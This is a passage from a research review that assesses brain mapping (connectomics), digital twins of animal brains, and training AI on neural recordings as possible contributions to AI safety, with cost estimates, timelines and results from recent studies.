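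That microscope is very fast, but it also dissolves each layer of tissue after imaging it, to reach the next. Researchers therefore can't stain the same tissue again for another protein, and the most promising way to cut proofreading costs requires staining it several times.

### The maps that exist

| Map | Date | Size | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | about 300 neurons | Complete, with about ten datasets now |
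| Fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 neurons | Complete |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | about 140,000 neurons | Complete and proofread |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025, journal paper 2026 | 166,000 neurons, 125 million synapses | Complete and proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 1,500 neurons thoroughly traced |
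| Human temporal cortex | 2021, journal paper 2024 | 1 mm³, about 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons fully proofread |

The male fly map has more neurons than any other finished map. It took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord is now complete too, so researchers can begin to see how much individual flies differ.

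The mouse sample is much smaller than a whole brain, but it has activity recordings from some of the same cells. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the MICrONS team filmed calcium signals in excitatory neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial images, then imaged the same cubic millimetre with an electron microscope and matched the cells in the recordings to those in the microscope images. The team cut the sample into 25,000 slices, and the finished dataset takes up 1.6 petabytes, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*.

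The nearest thing for a whole vertebrate brain is a larval zebrafish dataset that records activity and wiring from the same fish. Januszewski and Jain's team released a preliminary version in 2026. They have also announced a dataset that combines wiring with molecular cell types across the whole brain. Both are closer to what emulation researchers want than a wiring map alone, but they take a long time to produce. Schons says the project to record and map the same fish began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million. The fully proofread zebrafish map was still to come in September 2026.

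### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the estimate and includes $400 million a year for two years of alignment and tracing, for a total of $8–22 billion. Nearly all of that would pay people to correct errors in the software's tracing.

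Even the proofreading figure may be low. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years. That is less than three hours for each of 70 million neurons, but Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40. Schons also says proofreading alone currently costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $70 billion for the whole brain. Wellcome must have assumed that software would improve or that people would leave many small branches unchecked.

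Better software has since arrived. Google trained PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already corrected, so that it learned what real neurons look like. When the system proposes joining two fragments, it scores whether the result is biologically plausible and rejects the bad ones. Applied to Wellcome's estimate, its 80-fold cut in human proofreading gives:

| Step | 2023 estimate | With 80-fold less proofreading |
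|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion |

A second way of doing the sum is less favourable. PATHFINDER gets through about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of one person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take

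(5 × 10¹¹) ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

or about 3,700 person-years. At Wellcome's implied wages this would cost $260–780 million. Either way, proofreading no longer makes the project absurd. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that it now costs about as much as imaging, though they apply this only to volumes of around a cubic millimetre.

Alignment and tracing then become the biggest cost. Payne expects more efficient software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper.

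The lowest cost projection is in the NeuroAI roadmap, where Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that a mouse connectome might cost $7 million after $10 million of set-up. The estimate assumes that expansion microscopy replaces electron microscopy and that barcoding removes the need for proofreaders. Barcoding gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart. Mineault and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this will work.

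The first map would therefore cost at least $17 million, plus the cost of perfecting the method. Schons, writing in 2026, expects the first to cost in the low hundreds of millions and later ones tens of millions. Payne hopes for a 100-fold reduction within five years, which would bring Wellcome's total to $80–220 million. Funders who want a map of one mouse brain should plan on figures like these, because the $7 million price applies only to later maps.

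The set-up budget looks tight too. The fastest microscope Collins and colleagues list that leaves the tissue intact costs about $104,000, so $10 million would buy 96. They would need 1.6 years for a single pass over a mouse brain expanded 24-fold. The main pilot study used seven passes to read the barcodes, which would take 11 years. The pilot's voxels were about 18 times as large by volume, and at that resolution the same microscopes might finish all seven passes in about eight months. But then the barcodes would have to replace the proofreaders and make up for coarser images. Collins and colleagues say nobody has good measurements of how much barcodes reduce the resolution needed.

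### How far the cheaper methods have come

The pilot comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit in California that Payne helps to run. Its barcoding method, called PRISM, starts in a living mouse. The team designed 18 versions of a protein that fills the whole neuron, each with a tag that a different antibody recognises, and put each version in its own virus. They inject the viruses as a mixture, and each neuron picks up a random few. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are

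2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143

possible barcodes. The team then expands the tissue fivefold, and stains, images and washes it seven times to read them.

Payne, Sheridan and colleagues tried this on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain (*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, 2025). Software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake as it could in single-colour images. It could also rejoin a neuron across a gap, which would solve much of the problem of lost slices.

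These gains apply only to neurons that the viruses labelled. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* describes the result as a reconstruction of "a sparse set of neurons", but a connectome must include every neuron. The voxels were also 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres, much coarser than the about 18 nanometres that Collins and colleagues think is needed to trace every cell. Payne and colleagues want to combine barcodes with stains that show the outlines of all cells.

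They also need more barcodes. About 80% of the cells in the pilot had one to themselves, and the team estimates that the whole brain contained about 100,000 different ones. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has about 120,000 neurons. If 100,000 barcodes were all equally common, the share of those neurons with a unique barcode would be

e^(−120,000/100,000) ≈ 30%

Software can partly avoid this problem by matching only fragments that are close together. Doubling the number of proteins would allow billions of combinations, but the team would have to design the new proteins and probably add rounds of staining.

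Payne's December 2024 forecast of a mouse connectome in five years already looks optimistic. Payne expected the number of barcodes and the volume imaged to each grow about tenfold a year. Starting from the pilot, the volume would have reached 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and 1 cubic millimetre by now. But the results E11 Bio released in October 2025 were for the original pilot, and in February 2026 the group was still hiring people to scale the work up to a whole mouse brain (job advertisement, *Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy*, 2026).

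LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics, has come further with tracing every cell. Its developers expanded mouse cortex 16-fold and traced the neurons from light microscope images alone. Software did most of the tracing, and people corrected it. They imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need more than nine months for a cubic millimetre and about 390 years for a mouse brain. Faster microscopes exist, but they produce blurrier images, so the tissue would have to expand more. It is also unclear whether large blocks will expand evenly. A grant listing on HigherGov describes a plan to test whether regions larger than a cubic millimetre can expand 16-fold, which would be about ten times the current record.

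AI proofreading seems the least risky of the three because it works on electron microscope images, which laboratories already know how to make, and it is still improving. Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to its training data made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. But they say that a fly brain still takes years of human effort to check and annotate, and a mouse brain has more than 10,000 times the volume of a fly brain.

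### What to expect in 5, 10 and 20 years

These judgements assume that someone provides the money soon and that AI doesn't transform laboratory work first.

| Map | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse region, about 10 mm³ | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Whole mouse brain | Unlikely | Somewhat more likely than not | Very likely |
| Human region, about 1,000 mm³ | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely |
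| Whole human brain | Practically impossible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

A region of the mouse brain such as the hypothalamus, where many innate drives originate, is a practical target. Zanichelli and colleagues say current projects are aiming for 10 cubic millimetres. The US government's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to map 17 cubic millimetres, about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, by 2028. NINDS, one of the institutes behind the programme, lists eleven grants, including several for mapping the mouse brain with electron microscopes. The Princeton machines could image 10 cubic millimetres in about a year. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading that volume would take about 75 person-years, or three years for 25 people. A team interested in one circuit could finish sooner by correcting only the neurons in that circuit.

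The finished map would still leave out receptors and update rules, and a synapse's size would give only an estimate of its strength. Many axons would also enter from outside the region, and researchers would need other experiments to learn where they came from and what signals they carried.

Wellcome's target for mapping a whole mouse brain is 2033 to 2038, 10 to 15 years from 2023. Collins and colleagues also think a map is feasible in roughly a decade if tracing becomes fully automatic or the expansion methods mature. BRAIN CONNECTS aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, but the map itself would take longer. Schons thinks a map could take about five years and $100 million, but this depends on progress in expansion, barcoding and AI proofreading, and barcoding is behind schedule.

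Storage shouldn't stop the project, although cost estimates vary enormously. Collins and colleagues calculate that the raw images would fit on hard disks costing less than $1 million, while Payne says cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion. The estimates differ partly because they assume different image sizes. In practice, a team would compress the images as they came in.

A whole-brain map of a mouse would show where all those incoming axons start. If it were made with electron microscopes, it would still lack receptors and update rules. Most of the neurons would also have no activity recordings. And because the map would cover only one mouse, researchers would need several more maps to know which features of the wiring were typical of mice and which were particular to that animal.

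A cubic centimetre of human brain has twice the volume of a whole mouse brain, so mapping even a small human region would be a large project. It would also face a problem that more money won't solve. PRISM works by infecting neurons in a living animal, and nobody is going to inject 18 viruses into a living person's brain in order to map it after death. Human maps will therefore depend on AI proofreading, or on a way of labelling dead tissue that nobody has invented yet.

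The tissue is often worse too. Surgeons can supply fresh pieces of cortex, as they did for the existing cubic millimetre, but tissue from deep regions has to come from people who have died. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, examined cortex from eight brains preserved between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. In both electron microscope images and expanded tissue, they found irregular unstained spaces that increased with the delay. Researchers would need donors whose brains they could preserve very quickly.

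A human map would have the same gaps as the mouse map, and researchers couldn't fill them by recording or stimulating the same neurons before mapping them. They would have to infer much of what the human circuit does from mice.

**A whole human brain** can't be mapped in time to help if transformative AI comes soon. Collins and colleagues estimate that $100 million worth of the fastest expansion microscopes would take 34 years to image one, and electron microscopes about 1,700. They think a map might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, though they are very uncertain, and suggest exploring X-ray imaging before anyone commits a huge sum.

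In the earlier illustration, with a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI and a two-year adoption lag, a wiring map of a mouse region that takes five years has a 48% chance of being in time. A map of a whole mouse brain that takes ten years has a 28% chance, and one of a human region that takes 20 years has a 10% chance. So if a mouse region would answer the question, waiting for the whole mouse brain lowers the chance of having the answer in time by 20 percentage points.

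### The risk of mapping the wrong things

Other experiments can sometimes supply the update rules that a wiring map leaves out. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other information to build a detailed model of how the circuit learns. But for most circuits, nobody has done the necessary experiments.

A team could record receptors and other molecules while making the map if it knew which ones to look for. Expansion microscopy allows this for only a limited number of molecules. PRISM imaged 23 proteins, but 18 were barcodes, leaving five to describe the synapses. Each extra round of staining and imaging takes more time, which would be a serious problem if a model needed hundreds of labels, as Schons thinks possible.

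If a team finds out too late that it needed another label, it may have to start again with a new brain. The second map would be cheaper because the team would already have the microscopes and software, but it could still take years. If transformative AI comes soon, there may not be time to make it.

Wellcome recommends mapping many small pieces of mouse brain with activity recordings or molecular labels, to get the most out of a whole-brain map. It would make sense for a project with a deadline to map some of these pieces first. A few test pieces from the target region, each stained for a different set of molecules, would cost little compared with the full map and could show which labels help predict what the neurons do.

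## Models that predict brain activity and behaviour

A digital twin is a neural network that predicts how real neurons respond, and building one doesn't require a wiring map. Twins of parts of the mouse and monkey brain already exist, so they are among the few intermediate outputs that will almost certainly be ready before transformative AI arrives. It is much less clear how faithfully they copy a brain, or how they would make AI safer.

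### How to build a digital twin

Researchers usually start with the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They hold a mouse's head still in front of a screen, show it thousands of images, and record thousands of its neurons. They then train a network to predict the neurons' responses. The network's core, which all the neurons share, turns each image into a set of visual features. Each neuron has its own readout, a list of weights for how strongly each feature drives that cell. The network usually receives the mouse's eye position and pupil size too, because these affect how the neurons respond. Training adjusts the core and the readouts together until the predictions match the recordings.

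To score the twin, researchers compare its predictions with neurons' responses to images left out of the training. A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would make errors. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the variation in responses is repeatable and report the share of that repeatable variation that the model predicts, called the fraction of explainable variance explained.

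The scores often leave out the neurons that are hardest to predict. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 but analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) built twins for macaques and kept only the neurons they predicted well, which were 84% of the neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4, a later visual area that responds to more complex patterns.

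### How much recording a twin needs

In the NeuroAI roadmap, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to see how accuracy grows with recording time. The pattern fits

explained variance = σ(a log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each further gain takes a larger multiple of the recording time as the model approaches 100%. For example, the multiple that takes a model from 50% to 80% would take it only from 80% to 94%.

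They extended the curves to estimate how much recording would explain 80% of the explainable variance:

| Area | Recording time for 80% |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | about 3 hours |
| Mouse V1 | about 8 hours |
| Macaque V4 | about 26 hours |

A single session with modern electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, so V4 would require implants that stay in place or recordings over several days. The estimates are also a best case, because nearly all the studies used still images, and the test images resembled the training images.

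These times are for fitting individual neurons. The more valuable part of a twin is the core, because researchers can reuse it for new neurons and new animals. A poor core limits how accurate the twin can ever be, however long they record:

explained variance = R² × σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

Here R² is the highest value any readout could achieve with that core. It follows its own sigmoid function of recording time multiplied by the number of neurons.

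Mineault and colleagues fitted these curves to a 2021 study of mouse V1. The slope was 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core. If doubling the data moves the readout a certain distance along its curve, moving the core the same distance takes

2^(1.13/0.15) ≈ 185

times as much data. The difference makes sense because a readout only has to weight features that the core already supplies, whereas the core has to learn the whole transformation from images to features. But researchers can train a core on many animals, while they have to fit each readout to one particular neuron. With a good enough shared core, Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude, two or three hours of recording should be enough for good models of neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques.

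### The mouse foundation model

The best-known test of a shared core is *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). A foundation model is a large model that people train once on a lot of data and then adapt to many tasks. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video, from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. They then froze the core and fitted the rest of the model to new mice.

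With the shared core, models of the new mice needed less than 30 minutes of training data to reach a correlation of 0.65 with the repeatable part of the responses. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

The team also tested the model on kinds of stimulus it had not been trained on: still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The shared core improved predictions for all of them. For the striped patches, the model reached a correlation above 0.55 with 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of video. The model also reproduced the preferences of individual neurons. Among the 11% with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, its estimate of that angle was typically within 4° of the real one.

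This is good evidence that the core captured something general about mouse vision. But a correlation of 0.65 means the model explained only about 42% of the variance (0.65 squared), well short of the roadmap's 80%. Video is also harder to model than still images. And all the new stimuli were shown on a screen to a mouse with its head held still, which is a much smaller change than the new situations that worry people about AI.

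More training data improves these models, but slowly. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, covering more than 2.3 million neurons. One of the smaller models predicted the next second of activity from the previous second and the video. The correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity rose from 0.25 to 0.32 when the training data increased from 8 sessions to all 323. Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because the score compares predictions with single, noisy responses. Making the model larger than about 80 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, helped little.

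So more computing power won't improve these models much until researchers have more varied recordings. That is discouraging for low-fidelity emulation of humans, which would have to cover far more than vision. According to the roadmap, only about 100,000 hours of neural recordings are freely available, and the most common kind comes from electrodes in people with epilepsy.

### Accurate on the outside, different inside

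Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, showed the *Nature* model moving patterns and compared its internal units with neurons in the mouse retina and V1. One of the middle stages organised the patterns much as V1 does. But the early stages contained groups of very active units that responded to everything, and the researchers found no counterpart for these in the mouse. The last stage achieved its accuracy by combining many specialised features in a way that did not look biological. They called the model a "partial digital twin".

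*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) similarly argues that, for twins of mouse V1 in general, accurate prediction is necessary but doesn't show what a twin computes internally. A digital twin is therefore a simulation of a brain, not an emulation.

### Worms and flies

A model of a whole animal needs a body as well as a brain, because what an animal senses next depends on how it has just moved. Mineault and colleagues call such a model an embodied digital twin if it learns mainly from recordings of activity and behaviour. Other groups start from a connectome instead.

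The worm should be the easiest case, since its wiring map dates from 1986. The 136-neuron model described earlier is BAAIWorm, which a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024. It connects detailed models of the neurons to a soft simulated body in a three-dimensional world, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. But it reproduces only one realistic movement, a zigzag towards food, which is a small part of what a worm does.

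There is still no faithful emulation of the worm with 300 neurons, nearly 40 years after its wiring was mapped, largely because the map leaves so much out. Some researchers have proposed stimulating each neuron in turn and measuring the effect on the rest. If this works, it would show that the missing measurements were the main obstacle. Failure in the worm would make emulation of larger brains look much further away.

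Fly models have attracted more attention, and the publicity makes them easy to misunderstand. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes an accuracy of 95% in its account of Eon's 2026 fly, but that figure is for the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, which had no body.

Eon added the body and announced the result with a video. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the brain model and body are connected. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as touching food into input for particular sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two control turning, another sets walking speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. A separate model handles vision, and Eon acknowledges that this part is still in development.

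The connectome Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs. The brain model could therefore set a speed and direction, but other software had to calculate the leg movements. A video doesn't measure how closely the behaviour matches a real fly's. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that Eon had released the code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the code that connects it to the body. The mouse emulation is planned but has not been built.

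The newer map of the male fly does include the nerve cord, and its release led to many online demonstrations, including one of a fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that the Beat Saber fly barely used what it saw and had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others. In other demonstrations, people had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or changed its connection strengths until it did the task, so the fly's wiring contributed little. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

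### Predicting a whole fish brain

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one such recording into a public test. The recording covers 71,721 neurons over two hours, during which a fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half minute for every neuron.

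The models mostly beat simple guesses, but not always by much. One such guess was each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene. When the models had only four seconds of activity, 53 of 120 runs beat that guess at the end of the half minute. The models did better with four minutes of activity, but one that treated each neuron separately did about as well as those that could use information from other neurons. That is disappointing, because neurons clearly affect one another. Errors were also often larger in a region that probably plays a role in learning and memory.

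*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports very small errors when predicting the next time step from four seconds of activity. But each step is only a third of a second, so this is much easier than predicting half a minute. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers had an AI system write models for ZAPBench. One of these models simulated neurons and added a learned correction for how they interact. It matched several standard forecasting methods but did not beat the best video model.

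Nobody knows how accurate a perfect model's predictions would be, because brain activity is partly random and the fish smells and feels things that nobody recorded. Exact predictions probably fail after a while, as they do for weather. For longer periods, Mineault and colleagues suggest testing whether a model produces the right range of activity and behaviour, even if the timing is wrong. In one version, the embodied Turing test, a judge watches a virtual animal and a real one and tries to tell them apart. A good imitation could pass without sharing the animal's motives, so passing would be weak evidence of safety.

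### What a wiring map adds

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested model-building methods on a simulated zebrafish brain whose workings they already knew. The simulated fish turns and swims in response to moving stripes, and the researchers recorded 36 units in its visual and movement circuits. An AI system then searched for programs that predicted the activity. The researchers trained these programs on three patterns of stripes and kept a fourth for a final test.

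The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the familiar patterns. But its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern, because it had learned shortcuts that worked only for the ones it had seen. It also included false connections among some of the neurons and missed most of the real input to them.

The researchers then repeated the search, this time telling the AI system which connections existed but not how strong they were or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best new program worked much better than the previous one on the unfamiliar pattern. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with less than a thirtieth of the previous program's error.

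This suggests that researchers could infer much of what a plain wiring map leaves out by combining it with recordings from the same animal. But the test was easy in important ways. The circuit was tiny, the recordings were complete and free of noise, and the AI system received hints about how the circuit was organised and what some of its inputs did. The wiring map of the fish used in ZAPBench will allow a much harder test on a real brain.

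### What these models could do for AI safety

Researchers could use a digital twin to study how brains see reliably. They can show it millions of images, switch parts of it off, and look for the features that make a neuron respond. They can keep experimenting after the animal has died. If they found out why people and monkeys are hard to fool with slightly altered images, AI developers might be able to copy how the brain does it. A separate proposal is to train AI directly on the brain data.

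Bertram and colleagues' results show that reverse-engineering a twin may reveal how the twin works rather than how the brain does. Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by testing each finding in a living animal, but that requires the slow experiments that the twin was supposed to replace.

Twins might also predict how a person will perceive something. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI system could use these predictions to anticipate how its actions will look to people, or to avoid misinterpreting an instruction. But recordings of individual neurons in the human visual cortex are rare, and brain scans are too coarse to replace them. Researchers might get around this by training a model on macaque data and then adjusting it with human scans.

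For most purposes it would be easier to show people the image and ask what they see. A digital twin would be more useful where asking is too slow, for example if an AI system had to check thousands of possible actions. Even then, the twin would predict what people perceive, not whether they would approve of the actions.

These models are probably most useful for checking emulation methods. The simulated fish revealed a mistake that ordinary accuracy scores would have missed, and nobody had to map a brain to find it. A team that wants to emulate a mouse could first show that its method recovers a known circuit, then try it on a real fish. This could save years and a lot of money. But this check matters to AI safety only if emulation does, so someone who expects transformative AI in five years has little reason to fund it.

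Small emulations could also test whether copying a brain copies its motives. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal to simulate worms, flies and fish in virtual worlds and study how values arise in the simulated animals. Current fly models are poorly suited to this work because they leave out much of the chemistry behind drives such as hunger.

AI developers don't have much reason to adopt these models yet, because a digital twin of mouse V1 doesn't improve a language model and a fly emulation doesn't help a developer decide what to change in training. Neuroscientists are the likely users in the next few years.

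### Do brain data and bodies lead towards safe minds?

The most ambitious safety argument for these models is that brain data could narrow the range of minds developers might build. Many possible systems could behave intelligently, but perhaps only a few would be safe for people. Mineault and colleagues suggest that each extra constraint rules some systems out. Fewer systems can match both brain activity and behaviour than behaviour alone, and adding a body, a connectome or data from experiments that stimulate neurons would narrow the range further. They hope the remaining systems would be more like us and therefore safer, but they say this premise needs careful examination.

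A smaller set of systems isn't necessarily a safer one. Suppose 100 designs fit the behaviour and 20 of them are safe. If brain data rules out 70 designs and leaves 30, of which 6 are safe, then a developer who picks one at random still has a 20% chance of getting a safe one. For the claim to hold, the constraint has to remove unsafe designs at a higher rate than safe ones:

P(safe | fits behaviour and brain data) > P(safe | fits behaviour)

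There is some evidence that constraints rule out designs. In the simulated fish, the wiring map eliminated programs that relied on shortcuts, and the remaining programs performed better on a new stimulus. This matters for safety because a system that fails in unfamiliar situations can be dangerous whatever its goals are.

Recordings of activity seem to constrain a model less than the claim requires. The mouse foundation model predicts the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex fairly well, but its mechanisms differ from the cortex's. Similarly, a model could presumably match recordings of social behaviour without sharing the motives behind it.

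The evidence is mixed on whether a model that moves a virtual body like an animal's also works like the animal's brain. The roadmap describes a neural network that learned to move a virtual rat's body by imitating real rats, and whose internal activity came to resemble activity in the parts of rats' brains that control movement. But DeepMind researchers have made a virtual fly move using reinforcement learning and no connectome, while Eon's fly uses the connectome, so two very different controllers can evidently drive similar bodies.

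These studies measured how well a model predicted neural activity, or whether it walked. None measured whether it was safe, or even whether it was kind, honest or cooperative. The data come mostly from animals looking at screens, such as mice watching films, and these recordings probably contain little information about how to treat others.

Researchers could test this claim directly by training two models on the behaviour of a social animal, such as rats that sometimes free a trapped companion, and adding brain recordings to the training data for only one of them. They could then put both models in situations that neither had seen and compare their choices with those of real animals. If brain data made the model's choices much closer to the animals', that would be the first relevant evidence for the claim. The recordings would have to come from the circuits that drive social behaviour, which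 lie mostly deep in the brain, where optical recording is hardest.

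## Training AI systems on brain data

Neural data augmentation trains an AI model to match brain recordings while it learns its ordinary task. Researchers don't need to work out what the neurons do, and they can start with existing recordings. But developers already have cheaper ways to make models more reliable, and brain data would have to improve on those.

An AI model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. A network might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, then fail to recognise one on a beach. Correct labels don't fix this if nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass. Mineault and colleagues hope that training on brain recordings could help, because the recordings reflect some of the process behind a person's answer as well as the answer itself.

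### The combined objective

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Neural data augmentation adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × brain mismatch

The weight λ sets how much the brain data counts. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. If λ is too high, the model learns to imitate the brain at the expense of its task.

Researchers commonly measure the mismatch in one of two ways. They can add a simple layer that predicts the recorded activity from the network's internal activity, and penalise wrong predictions. Or they can compare patterns of similarity. They show the same images to an animal and to the network, then calculate how alike the animal's responses are for each pair of images, and how alike the network's are. In a simple version,

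brain mismatch = average over all pairs of (network similarity − brain similarity)²

Suppose a monkey's neural responses to a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 0.8, and the network's similarity for the same pair is 0.3. The pair adds the squared difference, 0.25, to the average, and training pushes the network to represent the two animals more alike. This method doesn't require researchers to match artificial units to individual neurons.

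### Early experiments on vision

Much of the early work was on protecting image classifiers from adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that make a network misclassify it. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters the image in small steps, calculating at each step how to change each pixel to increase the network's error.

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues showed natural images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. The responses were very noisy, so the team trained models to predict them and used the models' cleaner predictions to calculate how similar the responses to different images were. Networks that learned to match these similarities coped better with noise and adversarial attacks. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*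 (2021) instead trained a network to classify images and predict the responses of macaque neurons at the same time. It also notes that shuffled brain data gave no similar benefit in the mouse experiment, so the gain probably didn't come just from giving the network something extra to learn.

Mineault and colleagues collected the main results. IT is the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that is important for recognising objects.

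| Animal and area | Neurons | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | about 8,000 | ResNet-18 | Random noise, 10 categories | +22.5% |
| Mouse V1 | about 8,000 | ResNet-34 | Random noise, 100 categories | +12.9% |
| Macaque IT | 188 | CORnet-S | PGD attack on familiar kinds of image | +20.9% |
| Macaque IT | 188 | CORnet-S | PGD attack on unfamiliar kinds of image | +11.1% |
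| Macaque V1 | 102 | ResNet-50 | Strong PGD attack | +37.1% |
| Macaque V1 | 102 | AlexNet | Strong PGD attack | +18.1% |
| Macaque V1 | 458 | VGG-19 | Distorted images | +9.0% |

The largest gain is also the most doubtful. It comes from a network with a built-in first stage that imitates V1 and was designed partly with data from the 102 neurons. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried a more thorough set of attacks called AutoAttack, but had to leave out all seven networks of this type because the imitation V1 interfered with the calculation that an attack uses to find small changes that fool a network. A network of this type can therefore withstand PGD even when such changes exist.

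Mineault and colleagues point out a bigger problem, which is that most of these experiments compared networks trained on brain data with undefended networks. Developers already have a good defence, adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked images. A gain of 20% over an undefended network doesn't show that brain data works better than adversarial training, or that combining the two would help.

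### A test with an artificial brain

To make the missing comparison, Mineault and colleagues replaced the brain with a network they had already made robust. This "teacher" could supply as much data as they wanted. They trained student networks on a simple artificial dataset, using either labels alone or labels plus the teacher's patterns of similarity at three layers. These patterns came only from the teacher's responses to clean images.

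With the smallest dataset, accuracy under attack was:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matching the teacher | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Training the student to match the teacher gave about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training, even though the student was never trained on attacked images. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. Developers could get about the same gain by doubling the computing power they spend on adversarial training.

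Whether that point is worth buying depends on how much adversarial training costs. If it costs $50,000, $5 million is too much to pay for brain data that does the same as another $50,000 of computing. If it costs $100 million, the brain data would be a bargain, and developers could reuse it for later models. This assumes that the gain holds in much larger models, which nobody has shown.

The simulation favoured brain data because the teacher's activity contained no noise, unlike real recordings. When the researchers repeated the test on small colour photographs and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. A digital twin can clean up noisy recordings, as the mouse team's models did, but the network would then learn the twin's mistakes too.

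The simulation may also have been unfair because the teacher got its robustness from adversarial training. Learning from it probably added little that adversarial training couldn't, but brain data might add something different.

### How robust the brain's own signals are

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the robustness of neurons in the visual systems of primates by designing attacks against them. Small changes to images disturbed the neurons about as much as they disturb adversarially trained networks. If that is right, a network that copied those neurons perfectly might be no more robust than one developers can already build. People are still much harder to fool than networks, so some of their robustness may come from later stages of processing or from combining many neurons.

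Recent work with human brain scans fits that idea. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match functional MRI (fMRI) scans of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better than those matched to earlier ones, and better than an ordinary network, a network matched to random noise, and networks matched to scans for the wrong images. This is good evidence that the scans contain something useful, but the comparison didn't include a network with adversarial training.

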